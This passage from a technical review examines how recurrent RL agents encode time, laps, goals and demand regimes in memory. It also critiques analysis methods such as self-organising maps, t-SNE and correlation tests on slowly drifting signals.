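An agent that looks at the target when $x$ returns to zero will wait the right length of time. But $x$ does not give the total time since the red cue, because in a trial with a 50-frame interval it equals $30k$ after both 30 and 70 frames. A probe for total elapsed time would need a second direction that separates measuring the interval from reproducing it. Because the component is averaged over trials, it would also look like a smooth ramp if it jumped suddenly at a slightly different moment in each trial.

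A feedforward agent, which carries nothing from one step to the next, also learned the task, but it learned more slowly, was less accurate and generalised less well to new intervals. It used its gaze as a clock. After the red cue, its gaze moved along a fixed path, so its position on the screen, which the agent could read from the current image, indicated how many frames had passed. When the yellow cue flashed, the gaze left this path and took another fixed route to the target, and the length of the trip depended on the interval. Deverett and colleagues call this "autostigmergy", from a term in animal research for coordination through changes to the environment. The agent's units also carried information about the interval, even though the agent had no memory.

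The recurrent agent did not need a trained memory either. In one variant, the LSTM kept its random initial weights while the layers around it learned, and this agent performed as well as the original. The activity of a random LSTM therefore changes enough over time for other layers to use it as a clock.

### Time cells appear before training

In *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Lin, Huang and Richards (2023) compared a task that requires timing with one that does not. In the timing task, the agent received two stimuli, each lasting 10 to 40 steps, and had to indicate the longer one. In the memory task, it received a "left" or "right" signal, waited 40 steps without input and then had to choose the opposite side. They trained 50 agents with 128 LSTM units on each task and recorded 5,000 episodes from each agent.

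They classified the units by criteria from neuroscience. A ramping cell's average activity had to correlate with a straight line at 0.9 or more. A time cell had to have high temporal information:

$$I = \sum_t p(t)\,\lambda(t)\,\log_2\frac{\lambda(t)}{\lambda}$$

Here $\lambda(t)$ is the unit's average activity at step $t$, $\lambda$ is its overall average and $p(t)$ is the share of recorded time spent at that step. The score is zero if the activity is constant. To pass, a unit had to score higher than 99% of shuffled versions of its own recording, and its pattern had to agree between odd- and even-numbered trials. A unit could pass both tests.

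Time cells and ramping cells appeared in both tasks, with more ramping cells in the timing task. In untrained networks, almost every unit met the criteria for a time cell, but none did for a ramping cell. The time-cell test is easy to pass because its shuffled comparison shifts each episode by a random number of steps, which flattens the average. Any unit whose activity changes in the same way in every episode will pass, including one that fades after the last input. Time cells are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned to track time, while ramping cells are better evidence that training changed something.

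It is less clear what the ramps represent. Lin and colleagues trained further agents on the memory task with two separate LSTMs, one for choosing actions and one for estimating value. Many failed to learn. In those that succeeded, the value network contained ramps and time cells, while the action network's units mostly oscillated and almost none ramped. A value estimate rises during a delay because a reward $k$ steps away counts for $0.99^k$ of its full value. Over the 40-step delay, this factor rises from 0.67 to 1, almost linearly. A ramp may therefore reflect how close the reward is rather than how long the agent has waited. When the delay length is fixed, the time waited determines the time remaining, so only random delays could separate the two.

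In the timing task, Lin and colleagues trained a linear probe for elapsed time on trials the agent had answered correctly. The probe was just as accurate on trials the agent had answered incorrectly, so the agent's mistakes did not come from losing track of time in any way the probe could detect.

When the agent could walk around a small arena during the delay, its units again looked like time cells and ramping cells. Lin and colleagues shuffled location, time and the original signal, but only shuffling location significantly reduced the information carried by the units. The apparent time cells may therefore have followed the agent's position along its usual route.

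### One rotation can produce all three patterns

The three patterns can even be parts of the same motion. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *State Space Models Naturally Produce Time Cell and Oscillatory Behaviors*, used a state-space model as the agent's memory, which is a recurrent layer with a linear update. Each coordinate of its hidden state is a complex number. During a delay without input, the network multiplies it by a constant at every step:

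$$h_i(t+1) = \lambda_i h_i(t)$$

If $\lambda_i$ has magnitude 1, the number moves around a circle, and its real part follows a cosine wave. Over a delay of 30 steps, a coordinate that takes 60 steps for a full turn falls throughout if it starts at the top of the wave. Its correlation with a straight line is −0.99, so it looks like a ramping cell. If it starts a quarter turn earlier, it rises, peaks halfway through the delay and falls again, like a time cell. A coordinate with a period of 5 steps completes six cycles in the same delay and clearly oscillates.

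Lu and colleagues trained such agents to pick the longest of three stimuli. The agents averaged 88.1% correct, compared with 33% for guessing. By much the same criteria as Lin and colleagues used, 61.8% of the coordinates were ramping cells and 21.0% were time cells.

The sequence of time cells came from the model's design. The model's standard starting values, known as HiPPO, give the coordinates a range of rotation speeds so that the hidden state stores a compressed history of its inputs. With these values, the coordinates' peaks covered about 14 of the delay's 30 steps, both before and after training. With random starting values, the peaks covered only two or three steps, yet the trained agents still averaged 86.9% correct. Agents can therefore solve the task almost as well without a sequence.

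The way a task signals an interval also affects how networks represent it. In *Encoding time in neural dynamic regimes with distinct computational tradeoffs*, recurrent networks learned from worked examples, not rewards, to produce an output that peaked after 3 or 6 seconds. Although the required output was the same, networks that received a signal throughout the interval developed different internal dynamics from those that received only a brief cue.

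### A rhythm of four steps

In *A deep reinforcement learning agent trained for interval timing*, Pednekar, Garrido and colleagues (2025) report an agent that keeps time by oscillation. They trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The agent watched 20 video frames per episode and had to choose the action "Interval" on every fourth frame. It gained 1 point for each correct choice and lost 1 point for each wrong or missed one.

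Most of the 256 LSTM units oscillated once every four steps. The units with the largest weights for the "Interval" action oscillated most strongly and peaked on the frames where that action was correct. The first two principal components accounted for 86% of the variance in the hidden state. The agent earned the maximum reward on a video in which nothing changed, so it did not rely on visual markers. But agents trained on blank or constant video from the beginning failed to learn, which suggests that changing images helped the agent find the rhythm.

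The task almost guarantees the oscillation. When every frame is the same, only the hidden state can make the agent act differently on the fourth step, so it has to repeat with that period. If it repeats exactly, it takes only four distinct values. Four values always fit into three dimensions, so it is unsurprising that two components explain most of the variance. A counter that runs 0, 1, 2, 3 and starts again would also have its strongest frequency at 0.25, with a weaker one at 0.5. Four steps are too few to distinguish the three patterns well, and the same agent with a 40-step target would be a much better test.

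### Phases of a task

Jude and Hennig (2020), in *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, compared how strongly units respond to the phase of a task and to the agent's direction. Their agent, which has a 380-unit LSTM, walks up the stem of a T-shaped maze. Halfway up, a low tone indicates a reward on the left arm and a high tone indicates one on the right. The agent reaches the junction five steps later. Its only inputs are the tone and the colours of the surrounding walls. The network learned to predict the next wall colours and the value of each action.

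For every unit, they computed two indices from its average activity $R$:

$$D_{\text{turn}} = \frac{R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{left}}}{R_{\text{right}} + R_{\text{left}}}, \qquad D_{\text{phase}} = \frac{R_{\text{cue}} - R_{\text{choice}}}{R_{\text{cue}} + R_{\text{choice}}}$$

The turn index compares a unit's activity on the upper stem before right turns and before left turns. The phase index compares its activity where the tone sounds (the encoding phase) and at the junction (the choice phase). Many more units had large phase indices than large turn indices, which matches earlier findings in rats.

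This comparison favours phase over direction. On the upper stem, the walls are the same before a left turn and a right turn, so after the tone has ended only memory can separate the two. But the tone sounds at only one of the two points used for the phase index, and the walls around those points differ, so even a network without memory could produce a large value. The result therefore does not show that the network remembers the phase. A better test would compare the same place in two phases. In the key-and-door task, for instance, the agent could cross the same patch of floor before and after fetching the key, with the same camera image both times.

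The index can also give scores outside its intended range when applied to LSTM units. It was designed for the firing rates of brain cells, which are never negative, but LSTM activity can be negative. A unit with averages of 0.3 and −0.2 would score 5 on a scale that should end at 1, unless the analyst first shifts the values.

### Counting laps at a fixed time step

Phases usually come in a fixed order, so a network that only tracks time will often appear to track the phase. Lu and colleagues designed a second task to rule this out. The agent runs laps on an imaginary track and receives one of three signals at each step: running, end of lap, or nothing. It must respond to each end-of-lap signal with one pulse. It gains 1 point for a pulse within a short window, loses 1 point for missing the window, and loses 0.1 for each false or repeated pulse. At the end of the episode, it gains 2 points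 if the number of pulses equals the number of laps and loses 2 points otherwise.

If every lap took 35 steps, step 80 would always fall on the third lap, and elapsed time would be enough to identify the lap. The task therefore randomises its whole schedule:

- each episode has 2 to 6 laps;
- each lap has 10 to 60 running steps, drawn separately for every lap;
- each lap has up to two pauses of up to 25 steps, during which the agent receives no signal;
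- empty steps extend every episode to 666 steps, the longest possible total.

At step 80, some episodes are still on the first lap, while others have reached the fifth. Lu and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the lap from hidden states at a single time step, so elapsed time could not help it. They fitted it on half of the data and tested it on the other half, where it told laps 1 to 4 apart almost perfectly. The agent reported the right number of laps in every four-lap test.

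The design does not control for the time since the last end-of-lap signal. An episode that has already reached lap 4 by a given step has had short laps, so its last signal tends to be more recent. This difference alone probably could not produce near-perfect classification, because the times since the last signal overlap a great deal between laps. Matching states on this time as well would show whether it contributes to the result.

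It is also doubtful that the agent learned to count. It can respond to each end-of-lap signal separately, without tracking how many came before. In a linear memory, every such signal adds a similar amount to any coordinate that rotates and fades slowly, so the total approximates the number of laps even if training did not encourage it. The count may still have helped the agent estimate how much reward remained. Running the same classifier on an untrained copy of the network would indicate how much training contributed to the count.

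Within each lap, the coordinates again peaked one after another. The hidden state may therefore follow a similar loop on every lap, shifted a little each time. If so, a self-organising map could mix the laps together, but a linear probe could still separate them.

### Goals that an agent receives, remembers or infers

The XLand agent receives its goal at every step, so it doesn't need to remember it. An agent needs to remember its goal only if it receives the goal only once or has to infer it from events.

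In Lin and colleagues' memory task, the goal appears only once, as a "left" or "right" signal that determines the correct choice 40 steps later. They also trained agents on a version where "left" was always correct, so the signal didn't matter. For each step of the delay, they trained a classifier to identify the original signal from the hidden state. The classifiers succeeded throughout the delay in the normal version, but their accuracy gradually fell to chance in the other. Both groups of agents had the same network design and received the same signals during the delay, so the difference comes from what they had to learn. This is some of the strongest evidence that training for reward determines how long a hidden state keeps a goal.

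Jude and Hennig found a remembered goal in their agent by stopping it at the junction and repeatedly showing it the same image. They had trained a separate classifier to predict the agent's next location from the LSTM's activity, and the predicted location moved even though the agent stood still. It first went down the arm that the tone had indicated, then jumped to the other arm and later returned. The image was the same after both tones, so only a memory of the tone could explain why the prediction went to the correct side first. Agents trained on reward alone, without predicting wall colours, did not show this behaviour.

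In *Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Control under Regime-Switching Demand*, Haines and Baisa (2026) studied an agent that orders stock for a single product and has to infer a context, the current demand regime. Demand averages 5 items a day in a quiet regime and 25 in a busy one, and a regime lasts about 33 days on average. Orders arrive after a lead time of 0, 3, 6 or 10 days. An LSTM agent earned about the same as a feedforward agent at a lead time of 0, but 2.17 times as much at 10 days.

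Haines and Baisa plotted the LSTM's 128-number hidden state along its first two principal components. With no lead time, the two regimes formed overlapping but distinguishable clusters, and the first component changed sharply whenever the regime did. With a 6-day lead time, the quiet states spread into an arc. At 10 days, all states formed a V, with one arm for stock building up and the other for stock running down. The regimes were mixed along both arms. They conclude that the memory indicates the regime at short lead times and tracks stock in the pipeline at long ones.

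However, the agent receives most of this information as input. Its observation includes all the stock on order and the last five days of demand. Daily demand follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, and averages 5 or 25 depending on the regime. The rule "busy if demand is at least 13" therefore classifies about 99.7% of days correctly from that day's demand alone. This contradicts the paper's claim that five days of demand cannot reliably identify the regime. It also means that the clusters at short lead times could come from the latest observation alone.

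This also makes it harder to attribute the LSTM's higher reward to memory. Haines and Baisa trained each agent only once per lead time, and they note that the feedforward agent at 10 days was the furthest from finishing learning. The LSTM may still have represented the regime at long lead times, despite the V shape. Stock levels may have varied more and dominated the first two components, and a probe on all 128 numbers could still find the regime.

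In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) placed agents in ForageWorld, where an agent has to choose its own destinations. Each episode takes place in a new world of 96 by 96 squares, of which the agent sees only 9 by 11 at a time. It must find water and scattered patches of food, avoid predators and sleep. The food in a patch runs out and slowly returns, so an agent benefits from remembering several patches. The main agent has a recurrent memory of 512 units and earned much more reward than a version without memory.

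After exploring a new world in widening loops, the agents began to walk directly between patches they had already found. The researchers predicted each choice of patch from the agent's history with it to find out what guided these trips. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026), in a later post also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, report that agents preferred patches they had visited recently and those where they had found more food. This is good evidence that the agents remember something about patches, but it is behavioural and does not show where or how the hidden state stores a destination.

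Simmons-Edler and colleagues used ridge regression, a linear probe that penalises large weights, to predict from the agent's hidden state where it would be, relative to its current position, some number of steps later. They fitted the probe on the first 75% of each episode and tested it on the rest. They report that the predictions were highly accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, and they interpret this as implicit planning.

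Some of this accuracy may have simpler causes. In some experiments, including those behind the planning claim, training also required the agent to predict its own position relative to its starting point, which directly favoured hidden states that encode location. An agent walking steadily between two familiar patches is also predictable from its position and heading. The agents chose to sleep, and so did not move, on about 26% of steps. A stronger case for planning would come from moments when two agents stand in the same place, face the same way and then set off for different patches.

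### Single units, clusters or curves?

More of the results support continuous curves than discrete groups. Curves fit the counter in the interval task, the activity that Lin and colleagues recorded during delays, the rotations in the state-space model, the positions in ForageWorld and the stock levels at long lead times. Only the lap numbers and the demand regimes at short lead times favour discrete groups, but the lap groups come from a classifier that was given the labels, and the regimes overlap. The four-step rhythm fits either description, since a loop with four steps is also four clusters.

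None of these studies establishes that a unit carries a variable on its own. Jude and Hennig's phase index comes closest, but it cannot separate phase from place. When Lin and colleagues disabled time cells, ramping cells or randomly chosen units, performance fell by similar amounts, which suggests that the information was spread over many units. The single-unit results from Capture the Flag concern yes-or-no facts, which one unit can store more easily than it can store a long interval.

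An agent's memory seems to change in the same way as the variable it represents, gradually for time and stock and abruptly for a lap or regime. For elapsed time, a self-organising map will therefore usually divide one continuous path into pieces. The edge of a region such as XLand's "early in the episode" marks the analyst's choice of cut-off, and the agent's memory may change no faster there than elsewhere.

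## When is the structure an artefact of the method or the data?

A self-organising map divides hidden states into cells whether or not they form groups. Suppose an agent's hidden states are spread evenly over a square, and an analyst labels every state in the left half "true" and the rest "false". A map with 900 units will show the two labels as separate regions, and a state's winning unit will predict its label correctly in nearly every case, although no gap separates the halves. A clear region on a map is therefore evidence that nearby hidden states share a property, but not that the memory has distinct states.

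Even with a sensible bandwidth, the data or the scoring can produce other artefacts. Hidden states change slowly, so they can correlate by chance with anything else that changes slowly. An analyst may score a map on the same states used to colour it. Clusters can also look like the steps of a program when the memory actually changes continuously.

### The size and layout of a region

Stooke and colleagues describe their map as a shape fitted so that "its position corresponds to the density of the data". The correspondence is loose. K-means, which supplied the map's starting prototypes, shows why. On a line where the data have density $p$, a cell of width $w$ holds a number of states proportional to $pw$, and their squared distances to the prototype are proportional to $w^2$. The cell therefore adds an error proportional to $pw^3$. The total error is smallest when all cells add about the same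 amount, which gives

$$w \propto p^{-1/3}$$

In one dimension, a region with eight times the density of states has prototypes only twice as close together, so each prototype wins four times as many states. In $d$ dimensions, the density of prototypes is proportional to $p^{d/(d+2)}$, where $p$ is the density of states, and this gets closer to $p$ as $d$ grows. The neighbourhood updates of a self-organising map change the exponent but do not make the density of prototypes exactly proportional to $p$. The area of a yellow patch is therefore a poor guide to how much of an episode the agent spends in those states.

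The layout also depends on details of the fitting. In the loss printed in the XLand paper, a map unit at grid distance $d$ from the winner has weight $3/(3-d)$. The winner therefore has weight 1, units one step away have 1.5 and units two steps away have 3, so the neighbours would move more than the winner. The paper's text describes the opposite, so the fraction is probably upside down.

Even with the right weights, training a self-organising map does not steadily reduce a fixed loss. In k-means, a state on the border between two cells is equally far from both prototypes, so the error stays the same when the winner changes. In a self-organising map, a change of winner also changes which neighbouring prototypes count towards the loss, so the loss jumps and an update can increase it.

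An analyst can find out which parts of a layout are stable by refitting the map many times. In a bootstrap test, they draw 3,000 episodes with replacement from the original 3,000, fit a new map and repeat this perhaps 100 times. If two hidden states are close together on nearly every map, the region they share is reliable. The analyst needs to draw whole episodes, because resampling single states would leave near copies of almost every state in each sample. Two patches that stay apart on every map may still be separated by a fold in the map. The analyst can check for this by measuring the distance between the patches' prototypes in the original space.

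### Gaps in a t-SNE plot

Jaderberg and colleagues and Jaunet and colleagues both displayed hidden states with t-SNE, which can make weak groups look like well-separated islands. The method first converts the distances from each point $i$ into shares that add up to 1:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k \ne i} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between points $i$ and $j$, and $\sigma_i$ sets the width of the neighbourhood around point $i$. t-SNE then looks for an arrangement on the plane that reproduces these shares.

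Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace the exaggeration to a property of this formula. Adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}$. This factor cancels, so the plot does not change.

For example, take two clusters with a distance of 1 between points in the same cluster and 10 between points in different ones. Adding 9,900 to every squared distance turns these distances into 99.5 and 100. The silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are:

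$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is a point's average distance to its own cluster and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. It falls from 0.9 to 0.005, but t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture for both datasets.

Bergam and colleagues prove that every clustered dataset has such near-unclustered "impostors", whatever neighbourhood size the analyst chooses. They built one from measurements of 2,638 single cells, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original. They also took 200 equidistant points and showed that different, very slight changes to the distances produced strikingly different plots.

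Hidden states can come close to this condition. If each state contains independent noise in many coordinates, the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE hides that added amount. This can usefully bring out a weak but consistent grouping. *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017) also proves that the method recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. However, a wide gap in the plot does not establish that there is a wide gap in the memory.

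The impostor datasets keep the order of each point's neighbours, so the Capture the Flag plot is still good evidence that similar hidden states tend to share a flag status. It does not establish that the agent keeps a sharply separate state for each status. A silhouette score on the original hidden states would test that more directly.

A single point can also hide clusters. When Bergam and colleagues placed one extra point at the mean of two high-dimensional clusters, the plot no longer showed them as separate islands. In many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than they are to each other, so it becomes a near neighbour of all of them. An agent's recording may contain such a point, since an LSTM usually starts every episode from a vector of zeros. Leaving out the first few steps of each episode would show whether they affect the plot.

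Numerical clustering scores have their own weaknesses. Pandev (2025), in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, compared five agents on the platform game CoinRun and reports that a Deep Q-Network had a high Calinski–Harabasz score despite poor representations. This score is

$$\text{CH} = \frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)},$$

where $B$ is the variation between the centres of $k$ clusters, $W$ is the variation within them and $n$ is the number of points. Pandev suggests that the agent's representations were compact but carried little meaning.

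The evidence for this disagreement is weak. The paper reports no Calinski–Harabasz values, and the Deep Q-Network came last on both clustering scores in its table. The clustered vectors also came from a separate network that compressed each agent's camera images, so they describe what the agent encountered more than how it represented it. But the Calinski–Harabasz formula is still a reason for caution, because an agent that stands still produces near copies of the same state, and copies can raise the score. Copying every state 30 times multiplies $B$ and $W$ equally and $n$ by 30, so the score rises about thirtyfold without any new information.

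### Two series that drift together

Unrelated series that both change slowly often appear correlated, because the usual tests treat every time step as an independent observation. *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, in The Transmitter, describes a satirical 2021 study in which the neuroscientist Guido Meijer reported that the activity of 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

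The effect can be large within a single episode. Suppose two unrelated series each keep 98% of their previous value at every step and add some fresh noise. With $\rho = 0.98$ and $n$ steps, the variance of their correlation $r$ is approximately

$$\text{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\rho^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

When signals drift slowly, a 900-step XLand episode is equivalent to only about 18 independent observations. If all 900 steps are treated as independent, as in the usual test, any correlation stronger than 0.065 counts as significant, and nearly 80% of unrelated pairs of signals would exceed that threshold. If 256 network units drifted independently in this way, about 200 of them would appear significantly correlated with any label that drifted too.

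*Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) examines a well-known neuroscience claim for this problem. Several prominent studies had reported that 10–40% of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent an action value, which is the reward an animal expects from a particular action.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an animal learning to choose between two actions whose odds of reward changed from block to block. They paired its action values with 20,000 simulated neurons whose firing rates followed a random walk unrelated to the task. A neuron passed the standard test if its activity correlated significantly with exactly one of the two action values. Just under 10% should pass by chance. They repeated the test with real recordings, paired with action values from unrelated simulations.

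| Neurons | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Simulated random walks | 42% |
| Motor cortex of a monkey (89 neurons) | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats (39 neurons) | 23% |
| Basal ganglia of rats | 43% |

The test also passed 42% of simulated neurons that did represent an action value, so it could not distinguish them from random walks. Repeating the blocks to get more trials did not help. More trials are expected to make the problem worse for a random walk, because the significance threshold falls as if every trial added independent information.

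Requiring exactly one significant correlation creates a separate error. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that tracked the probability of choosing an action, in an animal that learned without computing action values. This probability correlates with both estimated action values, but noise often leaves one of the correlations below the threshold, and 38% of the neurons were misclassified as action-value neurons. The same error can occur with an agent's memory. A network unit that tracks elapsed time may correlate significantly with the phase of the task but not with time.

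As a remedy, they compared how each neuron's activity correlated with the action values from its own session and with those from other sessions. About 10% of the random walks passed this permutation test, as expected by chance, compared with 29% of the true action-value neurons. In an existing set of rat recordings, the test reduced the share of apparent action-value neurons from 32% to 3.6%. The striatum may still contain such neurons, since the test missed most of the true ones in the simulation.

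A later reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* (2021), defends action-value signals, citing findings from rats, monkeys and humans. It agrees that slow changes in both series make a genuine correlation hard to demonstrate. The older findings therefore support action-value signals only to the extent that their tests accounted for those changes.

### Tests that allow for slow change

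Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, compared ten ways of dealing with the problem. He simulated 10 neurons with slowly drifting activity over 200 trials and used linear regression to predict an unrelated variable from them. The variable either switched between two values every 50 to 70 trials or drifted continuously. For some of the methods, the table gives the share of 1,000 simulations in which the method found a relationship that did not exist.

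| Method | Two-valued variable | Continuous variable |
|---|---|---|
| Standard significance test | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation on random trials | 100% | 100% |
| Cross-validation on runs of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Fitting on earlier trials, testing on later ones | 1% | 61% |
| Linear shift test | 2.7% | 2.9% |

For the cross-validation and forecasting rows, any improvement over a prediction made without the neurons counts as a false positive. This criterion is looser than significance at 5%, but the rates are still alarming. Cross-validation fails here because a chance match between two slow series often continues into the held-out data.

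The ForageWorld probe from the previous section has a similar weakness, because its training and test data came from the same episodes. A probe fitted to many different worlds at once is less likely to rely on a chance match in any one of them, but testing it on entirely new episodes would settle the question.

Harris defines a correlation between two series as a relationship that holds, with the same prediction weights, each time the experiment is repeated. Repeating a recording is difficult with animals but easy with a simulated agent. Jaderberg and colleagues' probes meet this standard because they had to work on episodes that were not used to fit them.

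Two of the methods that Harris tested gave the right false-positive rate in all his simulations. One is the pseudosession method, which applies when the experimenter generates a variable at random. In Lu and colleagues' lap-counting task, for example, an analyst could keep the hidden states, draw new random schedules of laps and pauses, and refit the classifier to each. The classifier should predict the real schedule better than at least 95% of the new ones. The comparison is fair only if the schedule doesn't depend on what the agent does.

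Session permutation also works for variables that the agent controls, such as whether it is holding an object. It pairs the hidden states of each episode with the labels of another episode and repeats the analysis. Harris recommends at least five recordings, whose states and labels can be paired in 120 ways. Jaunet and colleagues' 20 episodes would therefore be enough to test their expert's interpretation that two memory elements are flags for the health pack.

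Exchanging labels between episodes is less informative for some variables than for others. If an agent always picks up the key near step 40, the labels from another episode fit almost as well as the correct ones, so the test measures only whether the memory follows the exact moment of pickup in that episode. For elapsed time, the labels are identical in every episode, so exchanging them has no effect and another comparison is needed, such as an untrained network.

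A significant result can also arise because a third variable affects both the hidden states and the labels. In XLand, for example, a small open world may lead to both short searches and distinctive images. The hidden states would then fit their own episode's labels better than another's. Harris outlines an approximate test for cases where the analyst has measured such a confounder. For each pair of episodes, the analyst removes from the hidden states whatever the confounder can explain linearly in either episode, then tests whether the remainder correlates better with the labels of its own episode than with those of the other.

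The linear shift test needs only one recording. It compares the middle part of one series with the matching part of the other, then with parts that start earlier or later. A genuine relationship should be strongest without a shift. The test's guarantee holds only if one series is stationary, meaning that the distribution of its values and patterns does not change over time. Hidden states that start from zero in every episode are not stationary early in the episode.

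Surrogates, which are artificial series with the same autocorrelation as the real one, can be unreliable. Phase randomisation splits a series into waves and shifts each one by a random amount. This preserves the strength of each frequency, but it also makes the end of the series join smoothly with the start. Real signals that drift seldom do this, and Harris found many false positives as a result. Moving the end of a series to its beginning leaves a sudden jump at the join. Hidden states from other episodes are usually better surrogates because they already have the right kind of slow change.

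### A map coloured with coin tosses

Scoring a map on the states that coloured it can produce a good result from meaningless labels. Suppose an analyst labels every state by tossing a fair coin and each map unit then predicts the majority label among the states it won. If a unit has won $m$ states with independent labels, and $m$ is even, the expected share of correct predictions is

$$\frac12 + \binom{m}{m/2}\frac{1}{2^{m+1}}$$

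With 200 independent states per unit, this gives 0.53, only a little above the 0.5 that the map would score on new states. But states from the same episode may share both a label and a map unit, and then they count as one observation. With three such episodes per unit, all three labels agree with probability 1/4, and the vote is right for all of them. Otherwise, it is right for two out of three. The expected score is

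$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = 0.75$$

| Independent labels per map unit | Expected score of a meaningless property |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.56 |
| 20 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.62 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

The XLand goal embedding may be close to the bottom of this table. Its 3,000 episodes and 900 map units give about 3.3 episodes per unit. If the embedding stays constant throughout an episode, a property that also stays constant would score about 0.75 by chance, not far below the 0.8 criterion. This calculation is only an illustration, because the paper's results for missing relations leave it unclear whether the embedding stays constant.

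The problem in the illustration gets worse when goals repeat. A random 3,000 episodes would cover about 1,400 of the test set's 1,678 world-game pairings. Suppose each pairing gives the agent a different goal, and a coin toss decides each goal's label. If the goals are spread as evenly as possible, about 400 map units hold one goal and 500 hold two. The expected score is then 0.82, so a meaningless property could pass the criterion. If the goals are assigned to units at random, the expected score is about 0.79.

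The XLand result for the number of options is therefore weak evidence without a test on new goals. The LSTM results are safer, because the hidden state moves between map units during an episode. If each visit to a unit contributed ten recorded states, a unit would hold states from 20 visits, and a meaningless label would score about 0.59.

Splitting the data by episode would not fully solve the problem. According to Stooke and colleagues, an agent in a given world always starts from identical conditions. If an analyst put a random half of the 3,000 episodes in a test set, about 59% of the test episodes would share both world and game with an episode in the other half. The split should therefore keep all episodes of a world-game pairing together.

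### The best of 900 units

Searching through many map units for the best one also raises the score that chance can produce. Suppose a property is meaningless and true in half of the episodes, and each episode counts as one observation. For each unit, the analyst picks the cut-off on distance that separates true from false best and lets either side count as "true". With $n_1$ true and $n_0$ false observations, the probability that the difference $D$ between the two shares below the cut-off exceeds a value $x$ is approximately

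$$P(D > x) \approx 2\exp\left(-2x^2\,\frac{n_1 n_0}{n_1+n_0}\right)$$

Balanced accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 D$. If the units were independent, setting the probability to 1 in 900 would give a typical value for the best unit. Neighbouring prototypes are similar, so the real inflation would be smaller.

| Episodes | Typical unit | Best of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| 3,000 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

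Stooke and colleagues found single units that scored above 0.75 with 3,000 episodes, so selection alone probably doesn't explain the scores. With 100 episodes, a similar search could come close to 0.7 by chance. Choosing the unit on one set of episodes and scoring it on another corrects for this.

Brain-imaging researchers argued publicly about a similar "non-independence error", in which researchers use the same data to select a result and to measure its strength. Discover magazine reported on a paper in which Ed Vul and colleagues accused a large share of studies of emotion, personality and social cognition of making this error. It may well have made the studies' results look much more impressive than they were.

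### Discrete states in a continuous memory

A clustering can be stable and correctly scored and still suggest the wrong kind of process. In the early 1990s, researchers trained recurrent networks to recognise simple artificial languages, divided the hidden states into regions, and recorded which region each input symbol led to. This gave them a finite-state machine, a diagram with a fixed number of states and arrows between them. An analyst who interprets an agent's clusters as "searching", "carrying" and "waiting at the goal" is drawing a similar diagram.

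Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that finite-state diagrams extracted from recurrent networks can be illusory. Two states of a finite-state machine count as the same only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Clustering instead groups hidden states that are close together now. In the key-and-door task, an agent looking for the key might have almost the same hidden state whether its goal is red or blue. A map would then place both states in one "searching" cell, even though they must lead to different actions at the doors.

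Kolen's main example is a network with three recurrent units whose output is A or B depending on the sign of one unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. The points gave the same output at first, but from the seventh step some gave A and others B. After 50 steps, they had spread over the whole range of states that the network visits. An extracted machine that treated the starting points as one state would need several transitions out of that state, with nothing to determine which one is taken, even though the network is deterministic.

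Smaller clusters only delay the split. Another of Kolen's examples is the rule that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Two values that start 0.001 apart are about 0.5 apart after nine steps. Making the clusters ten times narrower delays the split by only three or four steps.

He also shows that the analyst's choice of regions can determine how complex a system appears. In his example, a camera photographs a dot on a spinning wheel at regular intervals, and an observer writes "l" or "r" for the side it is on. The record consists of runs of r's and l's of nearly equal length. To recognise such records for wheels of every speed, a machine has to compare the lengths of arbitrarily long runs, which no finite-state machine can do. Dividing the circle into three regions instead of two produces records that require an even more powerful kind of machine, although the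 wheel itself is just as simple.

When an agent's memory oscillates in a smooth loop, k-means will divide the loop into as many phases as the analyst requests, whether four or seven. Both descriptions may predict the agent's next cluster well, but the analyst chose the number of phases.

One response to Kolen is to make the network discrete. Das and Mozer accept that continuous dynamics are a poor match for a finite-state machine. Their architecture, DOLCE, uses a clustering step to pull the hidden state towards one of a finite set of states during learning. They assume that the task needs such a set and that inaccurate weights add noise to it. Kolen also discusses work by Zeng and colleagues, who replaced the network's smooth state function with a step function. He objects that efficient methods for learning finite-state machines already existed. For reading an agent's memory, the more important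 limitation is that both designs impose the discreteness that the analyst wants to test for.

Jacobsson and Ziemke (2005), in *CrySSMEx, a Novel Rule Extractor for Recurrent Neural Networks*, start with a probabilistic machine and refine it until every transition is deterministic. This addresses the problem of several arrows leaving one state for the same input, at least in the recorded data. The machine may still be wrong on longer sequences if nearby network states keep moving apart.

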